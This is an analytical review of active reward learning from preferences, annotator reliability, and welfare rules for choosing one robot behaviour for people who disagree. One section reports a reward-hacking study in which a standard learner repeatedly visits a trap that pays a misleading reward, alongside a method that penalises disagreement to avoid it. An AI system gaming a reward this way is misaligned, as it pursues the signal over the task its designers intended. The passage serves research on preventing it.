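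*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* makes information gain practical to compute for neural networks by tracking uncertainty over 200 numbers instead of over every weight. The method can draw 100 plausible reward models without training each one, and it ran about five times faster than an ensemble of five models. In tests with five ways of representing uncertainty, information gain was the best way of choosing questions overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy.

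### Model disagreement and human disagreement

Reward models disagree when they are trained on too few labels, and more labels reduce this disagreement, but people with different preferences keep disagreeing however many labels they give. A learner that pools everyone's labels can't represent disagreement between people, so it can treat that disagreement as a sign of too few labels.

If equal numbers of people like Ana and Ben label the cup comparison, the pooled prediction settles at 46.6% for segment A, where entropy is almost at its maximum. A program that picks the questions with the highest entropy would therefore keep picking this comparison.

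Ensemble disagreement falls slowly because the pooled gap is only −0.14, so small differences in training can put models on either side of zero. If the models' gaps vary as much as random variation in the labels would cause, about 590 labels are needed before 95% of the models agree on which segment is better, and the extra labels would only confirm that B is slightly ahead. If everyone in the crowd had Ana's weights, about nine labels would be enough.

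Information gain works better, at least in theory. The expected gain from another label on the same comparison falls to roughly $0.7/n$ bits after $n$ labels, whether or not people agree. But robot datasets contain many near-copies of the same motion, and a neural network may treat each one as partly new. When two reward gaps are equally uncertain, the expected gain is also over five times as high for a comparison predicted at 50% as for one predicted at 95%. Conflicting preferences push predictions towards 50%, which makes the program more likely to choose contested comparisons.

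Active querying can affect what a pooled reward learns as well as how fast, because it changes which segments appear in the comparisons. When people differ, the pooled ranking depends on that mix. A better option is to store annotator codes, so the program can work out which kind of person each annotator is, usually from a few answers.

### When a less reliable annotator is more informative

The same formula can score each pairing of a question with an annotator. To predict an annotator's answer, the program multiplies each reward gap by that annotator's reliability coefficient. It then looks for the pairing with the highest gain.

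*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies how to choose whom to ask. Its program draws a question at random, then picks the annotator whose answer is expected to leave the smallest error in the learned reward. The method assumes that every annotator's coefficient is known in advance and that all annotators share one reward. One of the paper's two error measures is equivalent to information gain.

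They found that the most reliable annotator is often not the best one to ask. The table shows why, using two examples of what a program might need to learn. In the first, A's reward is either 1.4 above B's or 1.4 below it. In the second, A's reward is already known to be higher, but the gap could be 0.5 or 3.0. In each example, the two possibilities are equally likely.

| Annotator's coefficient | Gain when the question is which segment is better | Gain when the question is how much better |
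|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 1 | 0.28 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 4 | 0.96 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 10 | 1.00 bits | 0.003 bits |

An annotator with a coefficient of 10 chooses A almost every time whether the gap is small or large, so the answer doesn't show how large the gap is. An annotator with a coefficient of 1 chooses A 62% of the time for the small gap and 95% for the large one, so each answer gives some evidence about the size.

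Barnett and colleagues tested this on simulated choices between restaurants with three features (cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans). The 21 annotators had coefficients evenly spaced from 0 to 4. In 100 runs of 100 questions, each run with a different true reward, their method learned the weights more accurately than always asking the most reliable annotator, asking one at random, or always asking the one with a coefficient of 1. It first asked reliable annotators, to learn which features were good or bad, and moved to less reliable ones when it needed to learn how good or bad each feature was.

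Even the "less reliable" annotators in this test were fairly accurate, because the rewards being compared typically differed by around 30. By a rough calculation, an annotator with a coefficient of 1 would err on 2% or 3% of the random comparisons, and one with a coefficient of 0.2 on about 10%. Real crowds probably make more errors.

The effect also requires people to err more often when the gap is small. Someone who presses the wrong key 20% of the time regardless of the gap chooses A 80% of the time in both cases, so their answers give no information about the gap's size.

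A reliable annotator can also reveal sizes if the program can choose the questions. The program could keep slowing segment A down until Ana switches to B, and the switching point would show how she trades speed against clearance. Barnett and colleagues drew questions at random to isolate the choice of annotator, so their program could not do this. They also counted an error in the overall scale of the weights as an error in the reward, although doubling every weight never changes which behaviour is best. Some of the advantage they measured may therefore be accuracy that a robot does not need.

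### Acting now or asking first

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) also consider when to ask. At each step, their program either acts and collects a reward it can't see, or asks an annotator to compare two outcomes. Asking uses up the step and may also cost money. To decide, the program simulates possible futures several steps ahead and weighs the later benefit of an answer against the step and any money spent to get it.

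Their main example is recommending one of three conferences to a student. The conferences have different mixes of three kinds of paper, worth 8, 5 and 1 to the student. Knowing how the student ranks the three kinds isn't enough to choose a conference. If the best kind is worth 8, the first conference is better than the second, averaging 6.6 against 5.6. If it is worth 6, the ranking of the kinds is the same but the second conference is better, averaging 5.2 against 5.0. A robot has the same problem when it chooses between a fast motion that occasionally brushes the laptop and a slower one that never does.

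Freedman and colleagues ran 20 such problems 25 times each, with 1,000 steps per run. The program could question three professors, with coefficients of 0, 0.01 and 50, and each question used up a step but carried no other penalty. The planning method earned more reward, discounted over time, than methods that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stuck with their best guess. It also learned the values of the papers more accurately. When the program could choose when to ask but was given a random professor, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

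These comparisons give the planner an advantage because the exploring methods always asked the professor with a coefficient of 0.01, who picks the better of two papers only 51.7% of the time even when the papers' values differ by 7. None of the methods compared with the planner always asked the most accurate professor, so the results don't show how much the planner improves on that simple rule.

Freedman and colleagues argue that the 0.01 professor can be the more informative one, because the accurate one never errs and so never reveals the size of a gap. This is true in principle, but distinguishing a gap of 1 from a gap of 3 with reasonable confidence would take about 40,000 answers from the noisy professor, and each run had 1,000 steps. Choosing a professor probably helped mainly by avoiding the two who were close to random.

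In a second test, COVID-19 tests of different accuracy and price served as the annotators, and the program had to find the better of two vaccines. The planner found it while paying for few tests. A method that vaccinated at random and never tested earned slightly more reward on average, but it did not identify the better vaccine.

The planner needs every annotator's coefficient as an input, and a separate step estimates these coefficients. All annotators answer the same comparison many times, and each annotator's log-odds of choosing the better option give their coefficient up to a common scale. Freedman and colleagues call the estimates accurate, based on a mean squared error of 0.061 in simulation with true coefficients of 0.01 and 1. However, they rescaled the larger estimate to exactly 1, so nearly all the error is in the smaller one, which was typically off by at least 0.25. Estimates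 this rough are good enough to recognise a poor annotator, but not to tell how poor that annotator is.

This estimate assumes that everyone shares a reward, and Freedman and colleagues leave differing values to social choice theory. They warn that reliability estimates could track seniority, education or cultural background, so the program might rarely ask some groups. If someone like Ben disagrees with the majority on about half of the comparisons, his estimated coefficient may be close to zero. A method that only reweights labels would still have his answers, but a planner would stop asking him and never collect the labels that could correct its mistake. Guaranteeing every annotator a minimum number of questions would limit this.

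### Estimating reliability while choosing questions

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* estimates its trainers' reliability during training and chooses questions by entropy. It doesn't choose whom to ask, and all the trainers can respond. Its experiments use small grid games and a simulator of blood glucose in type 1 diabetes, with no robots. The trainers are simulated, and they mark single actions as right or wrong instead of comparing segments. The learner receives the task's own reward in addition to their feedback.

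After each episode, the program calculates the probability that each action it took was the best available, and sends the most uncertain actions to the trainers, who mark them "right" or "wrong". Each trainer has a consistency $C$, the probability that their mark is correct. A "right" mark multiplies the action's weight by $C/(1-C)$, and a "wrong" mark divides it by the same amount. The program updates its estimates of $C$ as marks arrive.

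In the main tests, the four trainers were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The table gives the share of time that three virtual patients' glucose stayed in the target range during training, averaged over five runs.

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
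| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Having feedback produced 70% to 80% of the total gain, and choosing the actions added the rest. In the games, choosing the actions made little difference when many routes led to success, and helped more when the agent had to pass through particular squares.

A separate test on a game like Pac-Man compared a program that estimated how often trainers were correct with one that assumed they were correct 80% of the time. The program that estimated did well at every level of accuracy tested. The one that assumed 80% did better when that was the true figure, but did badly when the true figure was 60%, 40% or 20%.

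Every action in these tests has a right answer, so conflicting marks always mean that someone made an error. With real preferences, the formula could keep selecting the same contested actions. Suppose Ana marks a fast move past the laptop as right and Ben marks it as wrong. If the program rates them as equally consistent, their marks cancel exactly, so the action remains as uncertain as before and stays near the top of the list of things to ask about.

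### Scripted labels and crowd labels

The subspace study gives the most direct evidence on how well active querying works with a real crowd. Its main tests, however, used scripted labels, 5% to 15% of them wrong, on 12 simulated walking, maze and hand tasks. Each method started with eight labels and received 60 more. The researchers scored each method on how well it predicted new labels during learning.

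| Way of representing uncertainty | Gain from choosing questions actively | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | Yes |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | Yes |
| Sampling the last layer | 0.03 | Yes |
| The study's own method | 0.01 | No ($p = 0.08$) |
| Dropout | −0.02 | No |

Even with one consistent scripted annotator, active querying gave a clear benefit in only three of five cases. Policies trained on the different reward models performed about equally well, even though some of those models predicted labels better than others.

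In the study, actively chosen questions did no better than random ones on real labels from Yuan and colleagues' crowd workers. Its tentative explanation is that the workers held several distinct preferences, which its methods could not represent. The study's own method assumes that plausible rewards cluster around a single best estimate.

That explanation fits the arithmetic on contested comparisons, but Yuan and colleagues' ranked criteria and expert check should have removed many differences in preference. The workers could also have made more errors than the scripted annotator, or followed criteria that a sum of step-by-step rewards can't express.

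Researchers could separate these explanations with two scripted crowds that label the same segments. Members of the first crowd would share one reward but make many errors, while members of the second would have different rewards and make few errors. Researchers would set the error rates so that a model trained on the pooled labels predicts both crowds equally badly. If active querying still helped with the first crowd but not the second, the study's explanation would become more convincing. With real people, researchers could record who gave each label and run active querying separately for each person. If it beats random questions for individuals but not for the pool, differences between people are the likely cause.

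### Splitting a budget

Suppose three people share a home, and each is equally likely to have Ana's weights or Ben's. Ana has answered the cup comparison once, and the other two have answered nothing. The designer can also ask a more informative question, which compares a motion that scores 1.0 on speed and 0 on clearance with one that scores 0.2 on speed and 1.0 on clearance. The table shows how often the designer would correctly identify a person's weights before and after one more label.

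| Next label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana answers the cup comparison again | 84% | 86% |
| Ana answers the sharper question | 84% | 93% |
| A new person answers the cup comparison | 50% | 84% |
| A new person answers the sharper question | 50% | 93% |

If the designer can collect three more labels, asking each person the more informative question lets the designer identify 2.8 of the three people correctly on average. If the designer instead asks Ana about the cup three more times, the average is only 1.9, because the designer must still guess about the other two people.

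In practice, designers repeat questions to estimate people's error rates. Repeats look wasteful here because the calculation takes those rates as known. Suppose a designer has 1,000 labels for a larger crowd and reserves 200 to estimate how much people's preferences truly differ. In the earlier example, people matched their own answers 68% of the time and each other's 55% of the time. At those rates, the estimate is more sensitive to chance variation in the 55% figure than in the 68% figure, so the best split is about 160 questions put to a second person and 40 repeated to the same person. This gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points. If people want the same things, an even split is best.

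These 200 labels should go to randomly drawn comparisons, since actively chosen ones tend to be close or contested and would make people look more divided than they are. The other 800 can go to new questions. If the check finds little difference between people, the program can choose these questions by information gain for one shared reward. If the check finds a lot, the program should choose questions to learn about particular people or groups, as Myers and colleagues did with rankings.

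## Choosing one behaviour for people who disagree

A robot arm that serves one person at a time can use a different reward for each person. When Ana asks for coffee, the arm runs a policy trained on her reward, and when Ben asks, it runs one trained on his. This is fair only if each motion affects nobody but the person who requested it. If the arm carries Ana's coffee past Ben's laptop, her reward determines how much risk the arm takes with his property. A designer therefore has to consider who a motion affects as well as who requested it.

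In a corridor, in a hospital ward or on a road, a robot has to choose one behaviour for everyone there. Suppose the arm now rides on a cart that delivers drinks along an office corridor. Three people use the corridor: Ana, a colleague who shares her priorities, and Ben, who walks on crutches and wants plenty of room. Policy X drives fast and passes close to people. Policy Y is slower and keeps its distance. On a satisfaction scale from 0 to 1, X scores 0.9 for Ana, 0.9 for her colleague and 0.2 for Ben, while Y scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5.

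Sometimes the designer can avoid the choice, for example by sending the cart out when the corridor is empty. Alternating between X and Y helps only partly, because it gives Ben an average of 0.35, which is still worse for him than using Y every time. An average over days also obscures single events. If the cart knocks Ben over on Monday, a careful trip on Tuesday does not make up for it.

### What each rule would choose

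The table applies five rules to the two policies.

| Rule | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.63 | X |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | X |
| Score of the worst off | 0.20 | 0.50 | Y |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.63 | Y |
| Generalised Gini welfare | 0.50 | 0.59 | Y |

X has the higher mean because Ana and her colleague gain 0.4 between them, while Ben loses only 0.3. The last rule sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives each one less weight than the one before:

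$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n .$$

The table uses weights that halve at each step and add up to 1, so for three people they are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. *LEMUR* (2026) uses the same weights to measure how well one compromise policy for a simulated running robot serves several teachers. Putting all the weight on the lowest score turns the rule into max–min. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists a version of max–min that gives the other scores a tiny weight, to break ties between policies with the same lowest score.

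A designer can also move gradually from the mean towards the worst off with a single number $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

This is the ordinary mean at $p=1$. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ nears 0 and the lowest score as $p$ becomes very negative. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses welfare functions of this kind and treats each number in a reward vector as a separate user's reward. In the corridor, X wins when $p$ is above about 0.67 and Y wins below that. The designer can't determine which value of $p$ to use from the labels.

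A weaker test can sometimes choose between behaviours without any such number. Michailidis's *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* looks for policies with evenly spread rewards by comparing running totals of people's rewards, starting with the worst off. The totals are 0.2, 1.1 and 2.0 for X, and 0.5, 1.2 and 1.9 for Y. Neither dominates, because Y is higher on the first two and X on the last. If Y gave Ben 0.6 instead of 0.5, its totals would be 0.6, 1.3 and 2.0, and Y would dominate because none of them is lower than X's. Every rule in the table that favours even outcomes would then choose Y, and the means would be equal.

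### Comparisons do not give a common scale

All of these rules except the majority vote assume that a score of 0.5 means as much satisfaction for Ben as for Ana, which comparisons can't establish. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Ben's labels determine the gaps between his rewards but not a zero point, because adding 10 to every total in his reward changes none of his predicted answers. As with the reliability coefficients, a large gap may only mean that he answers consistently.

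In the original cup comparison, Ana's fitted gap is 1.4 in favour of A and Ben's is 1.9 in favour of B, so B has the higher mean reward. If Ana answered twice as consistently, her gap would be 2.8 and A would have the higher mean, even though she would care no more about speed than before. A rule that averages fitted rewards therefore gives more influence to people who answer more consistently.

To use any of the welfare measures, a designer has to normalise, which means choosing a zero and a unit for each person's scale. The next table changes only Ben's scale, in two ways, neither of which would alter any of his preferences.

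| Ben's scores for X and Y | Mean | Worst off | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.5, as before | X | Y | Y |
| Doubled: 0.4 and 1.0 | Y | Y | Y |
| Raised by 0.6: 0.8 and 1.1 | X | X | X |

Ben's scores could be higher if zero were defined differently. If zero meant "the cart hits me" instead of "the cart makes me stop and hold the wall", both policies would look fairly good for Ben, and Ana would become the worst-off person under Y. Adding a constant to one person's scores never changes which policy has the higher mean, and multiplying them by a positive number never changes which has the higher geometric mean. Either change can affect who is worst off.

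A common normalisation gives each person's least favourite candidate a score of 0 and their favourite a score of 1. With only X and Y to choose from, every score is 0 or 1, and X wins on the mean by 0.67 to 0.33. Adding a third policy that no one would choose reverses this result. If the cart parks across the corridor under that policy, and the policy scores 0 for all three people, Y wins on the mean by 0.85 to 0.80.

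The geometric mean suits objectives that come in different units but have a natural zero, such as a robot's speed, which is zero when it stands still. Ben's satisfaction has no such zero. *FairDICE* (2025) uses a closely related measure, Nash social welfare, to balance speed, height and energy efficiency in a simulated hopping robot. Its policies came close to the best trade-offs that other methods found, and sometimes improved on them. A replication study, *[re] Fairdice* (2026), confirmed many of the theoretical claims but found an error.

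Simulations can avoid the problem because the researchers write the users' rewards. Kim and colleagues, for example, gave every scripted user a score from 0 to 1, so they could calculate their welfare measures directly. With real people, a designer could ask everyone to compare the policies with the same two reference events, such as waiting a minute for the cart and having it brush against them. Setting these events at 1 and 0 for every person assumes that they matter equally to all of them. That is doubtful for someone on crutches, but the assumption is at least explicit, so people can object to it.

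### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned protection of the worst off into a training method for language models. It first learns a reward $r_u$ for each group with a version of expectation–maximisation that assigns each person to exactly one group. Then it looks for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

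where the second term penalises drift from the starting model. At each step, the program calculates the average reward that every group gets from the current policy, picks the group with the lowest, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. Once another group falls to the bottom, training switches to that one. *MPO* (2025) relates this objective to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. Choosing the weights that make the sum as small as possible puts all of the weight on the group doing worst.

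Finding the group with the lowest reward requires a common scale, and the published algorithm has no step that creates one. If the network for Ana's group gives scores around −3 and the one for Ben's group around +2, the program will keep training for Ana's group even if its members are already very happy with the robot's behaviour. The networks may start with similar scores, but training on the comparisons doesn't keep them similar.

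Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a policy trained on a pooled reward must fall short of what a distinctive group wants, and that their lower bound on the shortfall rises as the group gets smaller. The last step of the proof leaves out a square, so the published bound is larger than the argument supports, but the corrected bound still rises as the group shrinks. In their tests, a pooled reward predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time when the two groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times larger.

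They then trained a seven-billion-parameter language model for pairs of groups that wanted opposite things. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and also judged the results. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, first by one group's standards and then by the other's.

| What the two groups wanted | Max–min | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, 10 to 1 |
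|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or expert-level answers | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise or detailed answers | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly or unfriendly answers | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The middle column is a fairer comparison than the last, because the paper describes the users whose labels trained the group rewards as evenly split. The minority's gain looks large against the last column, but the lead over the middle column is between 1 and 8 points. The test used 50 prompts, and chance alone would typically move a win rate by about 7 points. The max–min model did lead in all six cases, which is some evidence in its favour.

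In a smaller test, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The pooled reward produced positive but wordy reviews, while max–min produced reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict was easier to resolve than the one in the corridor, because a review can be both short and positive, while a cart usually has to slow down to give Ben more room.

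In the paper's only control test, a vehicle on a small grid delivers goods to two groups. The paper shows the routes that different objectives produce and describes the max–min route as serving both groups, but gives no scores. This shows that the idea can be applied to movement, but gives little evidence of how well it would work on a robot.

Max–min can also give up large gains for most people to secure a small gain for the worst-off person. *Fairness in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Stock Trading* (2020) points out that max–min ranks an outcome in which everyone gets 1 above one in which a single person gets 0 and everyone else gets 100. Label errors can also stop max–min from protecting anyone. Suppose a fourth annotator in the corridor study pressed random keys, and the fitted reward gives that person 0.1 under every policy. The lowest score is then 0.1 for both X and Y, so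 max–min can't choose between them and no longer protects Ben. A designer should check that low scores reflect real dissatisfaction before using them to choose a policy.

### One judge for everybody's welfare

Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023), in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built fairness into the reward learning itself. Their reward model gives each step a list of numbers, one for each party. The program adds up each party's rewards over a segment, combines the totals with the generalised Gini formula, and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry model:

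$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(G(\mathbf R(A))-G(\mathbf R(B))\big).$$

Reinforcement learning then maximises the same welfare function. This gives more weight in each update to whichever party is currently doing worst.

The parties in the three simulations were, respectively, two endangered species, three kinds of resource on a grid, and the four sides of a road junction. In all three, the method had a higher welfare score than both ordinary preference-based learning and an algorithm that received the known reward. At the junction, it spread waiting times more evenly between the four roads, though the total wait was slightly longer. These waiting times are more informative than the welfare score, because the method was trained on the kind of welfare function used to calculate that score, and one would expect it to lead there if training worked at all.

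Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2026) used only synthetic labels in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added scripted teachers who make mistakes or give too much weight to recent events, and report that the method still balanced efficiency and fairness.

Their formula describes one judge who watches a segment and decides how well it treats everyone. Ana and Ben each answer for themselves, so their labels would not fit the formula. The Gini formula also sorts the scores, so swapping two parties' rewards throughout changes none of the predicted answers, and nobody can tell from the labels which reward belongs to whom. A hospital could still use the method if it trusted somebody, perhaps a ward manager, to judge on behalf of staff and patients. The outcome would depend on how well that person understands what it is like for someone on crutches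 to meet the cart.

The designer also has to decide what counts as one party. At the junction, Siddique and colleagues counted each side of the road once, so a driver on a quiet road had more influence than a driver on a busy one. Max–min over groups likewise protects a group of three as much as a group of 27. It can also miss an unhappy person in a group that is doing well on average. Counting individuals avoids both effects but requires a reliable score for every person, which takes more labels.

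### Disagreement as a penalty

Another option is to avoid behaviour that people judge differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* scores each action by

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)},$$

where $\mu$ is the estimated value, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement between several learned value estimates, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement between annotators. The number $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ divide it between the two kinds of disagreement.

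The paper's annotations come from three programs rather than people. One gives steady estimates near the truth, one is mildly biased toward a trap that gives a misleading reward, and one gives the trap wildly varying scores. Because there is one true goal, any disagreement means that at least one program is wrong. In a test on a small grid, a standard learner visited the trap about 16 times per episode by the end of training, while the full method almost never did. The method visited the trap 4 times per episode when annotator disagreement was left out, and 9 times when disagreement between value estimates was left out.

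The method's true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the standard learner, although reaching the goal was worth +10. The method seems to have learned to avoid the trap better than it learned to do the task. The paper also gives two counts, 10 and 274, for the method's trap visits in the last 100 episodes on what appears to be the same larger grid. Each count is about 93% below the standard learner's count in the same table, so it is clearer that the method reduces trap visits than by how many.

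The penalty has a different effect when people's preferences really differ. The next table applies the formula to people's satisfaction, using the strongest setting in the paper ($\lambda=5$, $\beta=0.5$) and ignoring the model's own uncertainty.

| Satisfaction of the three people | Mean | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Policy X: 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Policy Y: 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
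| Everyone at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One person at 0.9, two at 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The penalty protects Ben when the choice is between X and Y. But it also ranks the last row below the one above it, although the last row is better for one person and worse for nobody, because the formula treats an unusually pleased person the same as an unusually unhappy one. None of the welfare measures discussed above would rank those two rows that way, so they are a better choice once a designer knows that people really want different things. The penalty is more useful before that, when it can make the robot careful where labels conflict and nobody yet knows why.

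### Votes, safety limits and who decides

The rule matters more when people disagree more often. In the study described earlier, the four people who scored scenes of a robot moving among humans mostly agreed well, so one behaviour may suit nearly everybody in many situations, though four people are too few to be sure. A shared model like the one in the parking study gives a robot a sensible default in an unfamiliar home, but the people who live there may still disagree about how it should behave at a particular doorway.

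The best argument for serving the majority is that a vote doesn't require people's scores to be on a common scale. Two of the three people prefer X to Y however anyone rescales their scores. A vote also counts each person once and is easy to explain. But it ignores how much people stand to lose, and with three or more policies, majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A reward fitted to pooled preferences ranks options by Borda count, which can pass over the option that most people prefer, so fitting one can't substitute for a majority vote.

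If the same person loses every vote, it also matters whether they can go elsewhere. Someone who dislikes a café's robot can choose another café, but a patient can't choose another ward, and Ben can't do his job without the corridor. The case for protecting the worst off is therefore strongest in places that people have to use. It is weaker for minor annoyances, where a rule based only on the least satisfied person can make a service worse for hundreds of people to spare that person a small irritation.

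No number of votes from people in a hurry should permit the cart to hit Ben. Engineers can enforce such a limit with constraints during training, or with shielding, in which a monitor steps in to stop an unsafe action. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* describes both and notes that a robot can stay within every safety limit while still pursuing the wrong reward. A limit rules out some policies and leaves the choice among the rest open. But if the required clearance is so large that only Y meets it, the engineer who set it has already chosen Y. Basing the clearance on stopping distance and injury risk, rather than on how much room people like, keeps the question of what is safe separate from the question of what people prefer.

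Somebody still has to choose the rule. *LEMUR* leaves that choice to later work, along with how much to protect the teacher who does worst and whether it is right to combine people's preferences at all, and describes all three as questions of values. Kim and colleagues let the deployer choose the number of policies, and there is a good case for letting the site's operator choose the rule as well. A hospital, for example, knows what its robots are for, is responsible for accidents and can change the policy when conditions change. But it also benefits from faster deliveries, and the patients who give up some comfort for them may have no say in the choice.

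Asking the people affected is fairer, but visitors come and go, and the ones who fill in a questionnaire may not be typical. If the questionnaire makes people pick a favourite, they will divide over X and Y. Asking which policies they could accept may instead reveal one that nearly everyone accepts. *Hidden Consensus* tried this with chatbot answers and 20 people in Malaysia. For each of 107 prompts, three people said which of three answers were acceptable. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support.

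That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the participants accepted 65% of all answers, and people who accepted answers at random at that rate would produce the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. It mainly shows that people accept many options when they may choose more than one. Acceptance also depends on how strict each person is. If everyone in the corridor accepts a score of 0.4 or more, all three accept Y and only two accept X, but if they require 0.6, each policy has two supporters.

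An operator could combine the two approaches by setting the safety limits itself and letting the people who use the corridor choose the rule. Ideally, this would happen before anyone calculates which policy each rule selects. Otherwise Ana will probably argue for the mean and Ben for the rule that favours the worst off, and they will be arguing about X and Y again.
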